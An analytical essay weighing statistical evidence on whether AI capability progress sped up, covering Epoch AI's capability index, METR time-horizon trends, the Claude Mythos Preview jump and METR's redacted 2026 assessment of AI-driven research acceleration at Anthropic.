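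Starting at Claude 3 Opus instead leaves 17 events in 917 days. Their mean is day 490.9, about 32 days after the midpoint of 458.5. The standard deviation is 64.2 days, so z is about 0.5, and a constant rate would produce a result at least this high about 31% of the time.

Most of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from the 352-day gap before Claude 3 Opus. The second result isn't a fair replacement for the first, because we chose the new starting date after seeing that gap, but it does help us interpret the first. If records had been arriving steadily closer together, the gaps should have kept shrinking after February 2024. There is little sign that they did, and the dates look more like one long gap followed by a roughly constant rate.

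One long gap could be luck. If 18 records fall at random over 1,269 days, the chance of at least one gap of 352 days or more is about 5%. The 352-day gap affects z so much because it came at the start.

The result also depends on which models count as records. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, in the middle of the long gap, but Epoch AI's table has no score for that version. If it beat GPT-4, adding it as a record would lower z to about 1.8. Claude Fable 5 is also doubtful. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had it at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, but the table used here lists it at 161.00, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29. Removing Fable 5 also lowers z to about 1.8, and removing Fable 5.1 as well lowers it to about 1.4. Ending the period with GPT-5.5 Pro in April excludes both Fable models and gives a z of 2.0 starting from GPT-4, or 0.4 starting from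 Claude 3 Opus.

Earlier data support the opposite conclusion. An older edition of Epoch AI's index includes some models from 2022, and in it GPT-3.5 held the top score for 364 days, until GPT-4 came out. Starting from GPT-3.5 gives 19 events and a z of about 3.0, which a constant rate would produce less than once in 600 tries. Two year-long waits in a row are much harder to attribute to chance than one. Scores from before 2023 are noisy because Epoch AI has little data on those models, but records probably did become more frequent around the start of 2024.

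It is harder to tell whether they have become more frequent since then. If the rate of records had doubled in June 2025, halfway between Claude 3 Opus and Astra, then with 17 records and otherwise random timing, z would exceed 1.64 only about a third of the time. The test would usually miss even a change this large.

The records have been more evenly spaced than random events, perhaps because companies plan their releases. Random gaps have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, but the gaps since Claude 3 Opus have averaged 51 days with a standard deviation of about 26. Dividing z by the ratio of standard deviation to mean, about 0.52, roughly corrects for this and raises z from 0.5 to 1.0, which is still well within the range of chance. Because even spacing also makes a real change easier to detect, this result is slight evidence against a doubling since early 2024.

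### More releases, more records

A steady stream of records does show that models are improving. If new models were no better on average than old ones, the hundredth model would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating the 99 before it. The 168 models that Epoch AI has scored since January 2023 would then have set about six records, far fewer than the table lists.

But records can become more frequent without any change in the pace of improvement. Suppose the best AI anyone can build improves by one point a month. If a single company releases a model every six months, it will set two records a year, each by six points. If five more companies join it and the six take turns, so that one model comes out each month, they will set twelve records a year, each by one point. The Laplace test would correctly detect that records had become more frequent, even though progress had stayed at one point a month.

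Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that a higher rate of releases "mechanically looks like faster progress". One of its remedies is to draw straight lines between consecutive records and read off a value for every day, so that a month with three releases gets no more weight than a month with none.

New competitors explain only some of the records. OpenAI set 12 of the 16 in the table, and eight of those beat its own model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but the dates in the table show it passing between companies only eight times.

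The number of records also depends on how companies schedule their releases. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro were more powerful versions of models it had released about two months earlier. If OpenAI had released them alongside the originals, there would have been two fewer records, even though the higher scores would have arrived sooner.

Counting records also ignores their size. GPT-5 Pro's gain of half a point counts as much as o1-mini's gain of more than six. The four records from February to June 2024 came within 16 weeks and added only 4.2 points. The next two took six months but added 12.7 points, so in 2024 the index rose fastest when records were less frequent.

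Some of the smallest record-setting gains may not be real. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, and its uncertainty ranges for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro overlap almost completely. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

To check how much the small records matter, we can count a record only when the best score has risen at least two points since the last one counted. This leaves ten records up to April 2026. If we end the period with the tenth, z is about 2.0 starting from GPT-4 and about 0.8 starting from the first of the ten, GPT-4o in May 2024. Small records therefore don't explain the contrast between the two starting dates, but eight or nine events are too few to say much about what has happened since.

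GPT-4's long lead may mean that progress was slow in 2023, or that GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out. In the older edition of the index, it scored about seven points more than GPT-3.5, a larger gain than any in the table. If a company releases a model a year ahead of the trend, rivals who keep to the trend will need a year to catch up. An unusually early advance may therefore partly explain the long gap that makes later records look so frequent.

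## Testing whether progress sped up in 2024

Fitting a trend to the scores uses the size of each new model's gain, which a count of records leaves out. We can then check whether the trend's slope has changed.

### Fitting a trend break

The simplest description of steady progress is a straight line:

score = a + b × t

Here t is the date and b is the number of points gained per year. To allow for a *trend break*, a statistician adds one more term:

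score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The new term is zero until date T and then grows by c points a year, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at T. If the break date is unknown, a computer tries thousands of dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it becomes the straight one when c is zero. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra freedom. The usual charge is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

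BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

In this formula, n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted quantities. A lower BIC is better. The straight line has two fitted quantities and the bent line has four, counting the break date. With 17 scores, the two extra quantities add about 5.7 to the BIC, so the bent line has the lower BIC only if it reduces the sum of the squared errors by more than 28%.

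An ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for a break, because it assumes that someone chose the date before looking at the scores. Here, a computer searched the scores for the date with the strongest apparent break. If five of the candidate dates were independent of each other, and each had a 5% chance of showing a break by luck, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. Thousands of candidates don't amount to thousands of independent tries, because neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, but the search still produces extra false alarms.

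Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured how often this kind of test finds an acceleration that isn't there. They simulated AI progress at a constant rate, fitted a line with one bend to it, and counted an acceleration whenever the second slope was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio. This produced a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long the observation period was. When they simulated a real doubling of the rate with moderate noise, the method usually detected it within two or three months. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, it would report one at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as often when progress had sped up as when it hadn't. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then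 need other evidence.

### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the best scores on its index from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 in all. The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The bent line had a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a straight line, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5.7 in favour of a break. Someone who had given a break a 10% chance would move to about 39%, and someone who had given it a 50% chance would move to about 85%.

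We calculate from these figures that the bent line reduces the squared errors by about 40%. If Epoch AI had named 8 April 2024 in advance, a standard test would give about a 0.7% chance of such a large improvement if progress had been constant. Treating the date as one more fitted quantity raises this to about 3%, and the true figure may be higher because the standard test doesn't strictly apply to a date found by searching. The straight line already fit well, accounting for roughly 94% of the variation in the scores, compared with 96.5% for the bent line.

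To test how stable the result was, Epoch AI drew 2,000 new samples from its data and repeated the fit on each. The bent line had the better BIC in about 80% of them. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. Progress probably did get faster, but both the date and the size of the change remain quite uncertain.

The slope before the break also covers two very different periods. The best score rose from 104.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, about 17 points a year. Over the next thirteen months it rose by only 1.5 points. From April 2024 to November 2025 it again rose by about 17 points a year. Taken literally, these scores show a pause in 2023 and a return to the earlier pace, with no lasting speed-up.

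They probably shouldn't be taken literally, because the earliest scores are so uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the first, DeepMind's Gopher, is 82 to 110. If we start from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 instead, the index rose by only about 7 points in the year before GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change much without the models from before 2023, but that leaves only the slow year after GPT-4 for comparison. The index therefore gives good evidence that progress was faster after early 2024 than in 2023, and weaker evidence that it was faster than ever before.

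Later scores provide a partial check. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best scores up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They chose a date just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, when a forecast from the old trend would do worst. The four records that followed the end of Epoch AI's data, from December 2025 to April 2026, added 7.9 points in 156 days. At the faster slope, the index would have gained about 6.6 points in that time, and at the slower one 3.6, so it had not gone back to its old pace.

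### Eight curves, scored on later models

Epoch AI's first analysis didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve, and Epoch AI has acknowledged that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break. In April 2026, it published a broader test with four measures of capability and eight candidate curves.

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. The candidates were a single straight line, a line with one possible break, four curves that steepen gradually, a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. The separate lines don't have to meet, so they can describe a jump in level as well as a change in slope.

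Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores, not by how well they fitted all the data. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the scores of the next six months. It then added one more score and repeated the test, continuing to the end of the data. It had chosen six months as its main forecast period beforehand. A flexible curve gains nothing from following every wobble in the early scores, because it then tends to miss the later ones. This method deals with the search problem much better than a penalty does.

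With so few models, one unusual score could decide which curve ranked first, so Epoch AI recalculated the ranking with each observation left out in turn, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily values. Any curve that overtook the leader in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best-performing curves. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate and doesn't claim it is a formal test.

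On three of the four measures, progress sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving about two to three times as fast as the others. On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise rate. The curves give similar forecasts over six months but very different ones for 2035, by which time one of them may have reached infinity.

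The success of the separate lines helps explain why the first analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The first analysis used two lines that had to meet, so it couldn't show a jump. If capability jumped late in 2024 and then rose faster, those lines would fit best if the faster rise started too early. This may not be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, had already scored four points more than GPT-4o in May 2024. Epoch AI also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label. Over the same few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models use more computing power for each answer.

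Using a separate line for reasoning models may look better because of hindsight. Epoch AI chose its eight curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reasoning models to fit a second line to. Scoring the curves on later models shows which shape works once reasoning models exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

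WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that the pace stayed steady partly because recent training hasn't concentrated on this setting. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

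### METR's faster trend and the models that followed

The best evidence for a speed-up comes from a claim METR made in March 2025, before most of the data existed. When it introduced the time horizon, METR noted that the doubling time might have shortened in 2024 from about seven months to about four. The faster figure relied on a handful of models, and anyone who looks at enough short stretches of a noisy trend will find a steep one. But it could be tested against later models.

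The table below compares the two rates. Both paths start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 56-minute horizon was the longest when METR wrote. The other rows are the models that later set a record on the same tasks.

| Model | Release date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 66 min | 75 min | 94 min |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 87 min | 121 min | 109 min |
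| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 95 min | 142 min | 138 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 134 min | 258 min | 173 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 136 min | 265 min | 289 min |

All five models beat the seven-month path, and four of them were closer to the four-month path. No single result proves much, and METR's wide range for Opus 4.5, for example, includes both predictions. The five results also aren't independent, since every model attempted the same tasks. Still, they could have contradicted the faster trend and didn't. In the current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, o3 lies above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

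METR's older estimates also allow a comparison with the years before 2023, which the ECI barely covers. Horizons doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3.5 in early 2022. They then grew ninefold in one year with GPT-4, and doubled only about every eight and a half months from GPT-4 until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. After that, they doubled about every 4.3 months until Opus 4.5. Growth had been this fast once before, but only because of GPT-4. Since mid-2024, many models from several companies have sustained the pace for about a year and a half, which is harder to attribute to one lucky release.

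In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228 and calculated the doubling time again for three periods.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 196 days, horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year. At 131 days they grow sevenfold, and at 89 days about seventeenfold. The doubling time is shorter in the later periods on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks didn't create the speed-up, though they made it look larger. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The 196-day figure in the last column also includes old estimates for the three earliest models,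 because METR couldn't easily retest them.

Then, in March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in the statistical model that converts test results into horizons. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so a small part of the apparent speed-up was an error. At one doubling every 89 days, horizons double nearly eight times between the start of 2024 and Opus 4.5. Lowering the last estimate by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to roughly 92 days.

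The shortage of long tasks is a more serious limitation. METR argues in its paper that the slope of the trend is more reliable than any one horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would raise the estimates for all models together. That holds if the same tasks determine every model's horizon, but each model's horizon depends most on the tasks near its own limit. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. If those 14 happened to be easy for AI, they would raise the estimates for the 2025 models but not for the 2023 models, which would look just like faster progress. *How to game the METR plot* also points out that the topics of the tasks are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people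 on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

This test will be hard to continue. A February progress report from METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. *The Customer Is the Builder (2026)*, a study of how coding agents affect the economics of software, follows METR's rule of leaving out any model with an estimated horizon above 16 hours. The rule keeps out unreliable estimates, but it also excludes some evidence of fast progress. A model whose true horizon is exactly 16 hours is included if its estimate is too low and left out if its estimate is too high, so the fitted trend will tend to understate the rate of progress near the limit.

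### Whether the speed-up depends on the scale

All these tests assume that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of progress. METR uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling covers the same distance. On a linear scale in minutes, the curve would keep getting steeper even if the doubling time had not changed in 2024. The claim is that horizons began to grow faster that year than their earlier exponential trend.

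The spacing of ECI scores also comes from an assumption. Epoch AI supposes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If s is 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shape would space the models differently and could add or remove a bend in the trend.

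*General capability* (Lewis 2026), which compares the index to IQ, explains how this could create a false speed-up in both measures at once. From 2024 onward, developers released many new benchmarks in coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning. These separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do, and they suit reasoning models especially well. METR's tasks have a similar break between the shortest, which are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, and the rest, most of which need many steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. A small improvement on single steps thus becomes a large one on longer tasks, so steady progress would seem to speed up once models had moved past the short ones.

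If this is right, the two measures don't confirm each other. They are closely related in any case. Ho and colleagues found that ECI scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), so a bend in one will usually appear in the other.

The boundary between METR's short and longer tasks doesn't match the timing of the speed-up very well, though. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, well beyond the 30-second tasks, but horizons grew slowly for more than a year afterwards. The boundary also can't explain the rise from 56 minutes to nearly five hours in 2025, which took place entirely among the longer tasks. When METR left out the short tasks, horizons from 2023 to 2025 grew only about 20% faster than the main trend since 2019.

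Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different irregularity. METR assumes that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need. They dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose almost in a straight line at shorter and longer times. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

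The best models were inside this easy stretch from GPT-4's release until about the end of 2024. Some of the rapid growth during 2024 was therefore less impressive than it looked, and a trend that starts in January 2024 includes that growth. The slow growth of 2023 looks even slower, since these were the easiest doublings available. But OpenAI's o1 left the easy stretch in December 2024 with a horizon of 39 minutes, and by Opus 4.5, eleven months later, horizons had grown more than sevenfold. They doubled about every four months, in a range where doublings were no longer easy. The easy stretch makes 2024 a less certain starting date for the faster trend, but it can't explain the growth in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth is exponential.

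The objection about scale matters less for a timeline than for a claim about how much AI has improved, because a timeline is about dates. On the seven-month trend, AI should have reached a horizon of 289 minutes in July 2026, but it did so in November 2025, about seven and a half months early. Redrawing the results on another scale would not change either date. The forecaster did use a logarithmic scale to make the prediction, and a different scale would have given a different date. But that rule had worked since 2019, and from 2024 onward it gave dates that were too late.

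### Other kinds of work and higher reliability

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have worked hard and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore cautions that its result may not apply to work that is harder to check. Even within programming, the pace depends on the test. When METR's researchers applied their method to the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period. They suspect the time estimates for the easier bug fixes were too low.

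*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes a more general version of the objection. AI may improve more slowly at some kinds of work than at others, just as the price of wind turbines falls more slowly than the price of transistors. This slower improvement would leave AI further and further behind on those tasks, whereas a constant handicap would only delay the same trend.

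METR's researchers looked for such a difference. They rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same pace on them as on the less messy ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of the tasks was very messy. The average rating was 3.2 out of 16 and none exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. The comparison also covers models only up to early 2025, so it doesn't show whether the later speed-up extended to messy work. Forecasters have good reason to use the faster trend for a milestone that depends mainly on engineering that programs can check, but they have hardly any evidence about the rate for one that depends on running an organisation.

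Reliability may be another exception. A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In the original study, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon and doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* concluded that whatever AI could do half the time, it would do 80% of the time about 14 months later.

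In METR's later results, the 50% and 80% horizons have sometimes diverged. Some readers see little progress on the 80% horizon after GPT-4, rapid growth with the first reasoning models, and then a return to the earlier growth rate after o3. If they are right, models can now occasionally do much longer tasks, but the length of task they can do reliably has grown no faster than before.

The divergence may come from the way METR fits its curves. For each model, it estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

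ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(task length)

The 50% horizon is the length at which the right side equals zero, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it equals ln 4, so the gap between them is (ln 4)/β doublings. METR estimates a separate β for each model, so an error in the steepness of a model's curve distorts this gap. Nguyen and Fithian compared this approach with a version in which all models share one β, and the shared version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must speed up together. The better predictions therefore don't prove that reliability kept pace, because the shared version assumes it did. But the separate curves are too noisy to make a convincing case that it didn't.

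### A gain from one new method

Even if the speed-up is real, it may not last. Almost everything that sped up did so around the time companies adopted reasoning models and began spending heavily on reinforcement learning. WeirdML, where that training probably helps least, showed no speed-up. This fits the view that one new method produced most of the change, and that progress will slow again once companies have scaled that method as far as they can afford.

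A trend fitted to past scores can't show how long the faster pace will last. Forecasting with the bent line means assuming that the second slope continues, and Epoch AI's test mainly checked how well its curves predicted the next six months. A speedup from a method whose gains ran out after three years would have passed all of these tests. Evidence on how long the faster pace can last has to come from what drives it, such as the share of computing power that companies already devote to reinforcement learning.

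If the pace falls back to its old rate, models will still be ahead of the old trend. Suppose horizons double every four months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. They will have doubled six times in those two years instead of about 3.4 times, and the extra doublings would have taken 18 months at the old rate. All later progress then stays 18 months ahead of the old trend.

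## Telling a one-off jump from a faster rate in 2026

The 2024 speed-up became convincing only because later models stayed on the faster trend for more than a year. In April 2026, forecasters had to interpret a surprising result from a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It scored far above the trend on the company's own index, the AECI, as if Anthropic had made six months of progress in three.

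That score was consistent with both a one-off gain of three months and a doubled rate of progress. We could use later models to tell the two apart by measuring each model's lead over the old trend, in months of progress at the old rate.

| Months after Mythos Preview | Lead after a one-off jump | Lead if the rate has doubled | Lead after a jump, then 1.4 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
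| 2 | 3 months | 5 months | 3.8 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 9 months | 5.4 months |
| 12 | 3 months | 15 months | 7.8 months |

How soon forecasters can tell these paths apart depends on how much individual models scatter around the trend. Suppose the standard deviation is two months, and a new model comes out two months after Mythos with a lead of exactly three months. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6 in favour of a jump over a doubled rate, so someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give a jump a 62% chance. The same lead six months after Mythos would give a ratio of about 90.

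A mixture of a jump and a faster rate is much harder to rule out. Even after six months, a lead of three months would favour a pure jump over the path in the last column by only about 2 to 1. All these ratios are calculated as if the forecaster knew the size of the original jump. The evidence is even weaker because she doesn't know it, since Mythos may have landed above or below its true path.

### A larger model or faster research

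The return to the old pace over the next two months, which Wiblin took as a sign of a jump, was only slight evidence for one by the calculation above. His better reason was the unusually large training run, which could explain a jump.

Benjamin Todd also considered this explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A company that makes such a leap gets some of its future gains early, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate. Todd thought this was one of the two most plausible explanations. He also considered two under which the fast pace might last: AI might be learning general skills that carry over to many long tasks, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress. He doubted that AI had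 sped up research that much, but he couldn't rule out any of the explanations.

Greenblatt doubted it too. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated, with little confidence, that AI helped about as much as having every employee work 1.55 times as fast. He estimated that a fourfold increase in productivity would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, because research also depends on things that faster workers can't supply, such as computing power for experiments.

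By July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had used Anthropic's code output to reach a higher estimate. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa put this increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that a line of code was still worth as much as before, and that AI didn't write longer programs to do the same work. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. Even if he was right, Greenblatt's conversion suggests that doubling each researcher's output would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

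### How often jumps lead to faster growth

Older technologies can give some idea of how common large jumps are. AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, searched the history of technology for discontinuous progress. It extrapolated past trends in measures such as building height and explosive power, then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate a new invention had delivered at once. It found ten jumps that clearly exceeded a century of progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

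These cases show that trends sometimes break suddenly, but they aren't a good base rate for Mythos. A three-month jump is 400 times smaller than a jump of a century. AI Impacts was looking for inventions that were decades ahead of the old trend, while an AI company can gain three months just by starting a large training run early.

Earlier AI models are a closer comparison, but the two clearest cases differ. GPT-4 helped METR's time horizon grow ninefold in a year, and then growth was slow until the middle of 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved faster, as Epoch AI found when it gave them a separate trend line. With one case of each kind, a forecaster in April 2026 had little reason to be confident either way. The size of the training run made a jump likely, but it didn't make a faster rate less likely, because Anthropic could have trained a larger model and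 sped up its research at the same time.

### Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic has a practical reason to measure how fast its models improve. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles that speed, so that two years of progress take one. The company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development more closely before it reaches this threshold.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's case. Anthropic had used a survey of its employees, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

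In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

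When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it reported in the system card (the document on a model's abilities and risks) that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the same card. That is a faster rate, even though it falls short of a sustained doubling.

In the same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI capability had risen but the rate of progress had not kept climbing. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up research, which produces better AI that speeds up research further, so the rate has to keep rising. Naam's argument is therefore strongest against an explosion. A forecaster could accept it and still shorten her timelines if she believed that the rate had risen once and stayed at the new value.

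### METR's measurements

Two months of public releases were hardly enough to settle the question, but Anthropic also gave METR access to scores from newer, unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after an investigation from 12 August to 29 October. The researchers saw data on training methods, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

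Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, mattered most for telling a jump from a faster rate. The Indian Express reports that they finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, respectively. They extend the record to about six months after Mythos Preview. By then, the lead would be nine months if the rate had doubled, but still three months if there had only been a jump.

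METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models. If progress had returned to the old rate after a one-off jump, including those models would have lowered the estimate.

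METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate, according to Rodriguez. The result therefore doesn't depend on one unusual model or benchmark.

Some press coverage gives a different range, from 1.3 to 3. This range comes from METR's overall judgement, based on all the evidence it saw, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz calls this range a confidence interval, but METR gave it as a subjective judgement and attached no probability to it. The narrower interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in the benchmark trend.

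Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely, but METR acknowledges considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team. They had reason to be sceptical at the start. Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a company would normally have to increase its other resources enormously to double its pace. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes their conclusion somewhat more persuasive than if they had predicted it.

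### How much of the rise a jump can explain

The narrow interval for the benchmark trend can be misleading. It rules out an unchanged rate if the scores follow a line with a single bend, but if they contain a one-off jump instead, a line fitted through the jump will be too steep.

Suppose Anthropic releases models at even intervals over the year from October 2025, and their underlying rate of improvement never changes. Halfway through, in April, a larger model brings a one-off jump worth three months of progress. A line fitted to that year will rise about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the old trend, depending on whether it has to start on that trend. The jump could therefore account for a good part of the rise METR measured, but less than half. Removing it from an estimate of 1.9 times the old rate would leave about 1.5 or 1.6.

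Rodriguez reports that when Ord allowed for such a jump in the actual scores, the remaining rate was only about 1.4 times the old one. In the simplified example, it would take a jump worth roughly four or five months to turn a rate of 1.4 into an apparent 1.9. That is more than the three months forecasters saw in April, but not implausibly large. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. Dating the model from February instead of its April announcement increases its lead over the old trend by up to two months.

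A company usually has a model for a while before releasing it, so dating released models by their announcement and unreleased ones by the end of their training makes the latest progress look faster than it was.

One way to avoid the problem is to use only the models from Mythos onwards, because a jump would have raised all of them by the same amount. But there are too few of them to estimate the rate precisely. With five models spread evenly over six months and a scatter of two months, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.8. An estimate of 1.4 times the old rate would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the old one.

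Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. He is probably right, but the scores alone can't rule out a jump combined with a modest speed-up, and even Ord's reading includes a rate 40% higher than before.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has replied that the benchmark scores are the main part of the analysis that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the evidence it had to leave out made it take the doubling more seriously.

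### What Anthropic redacted

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed evidence. It warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

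Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details about what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to measure. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

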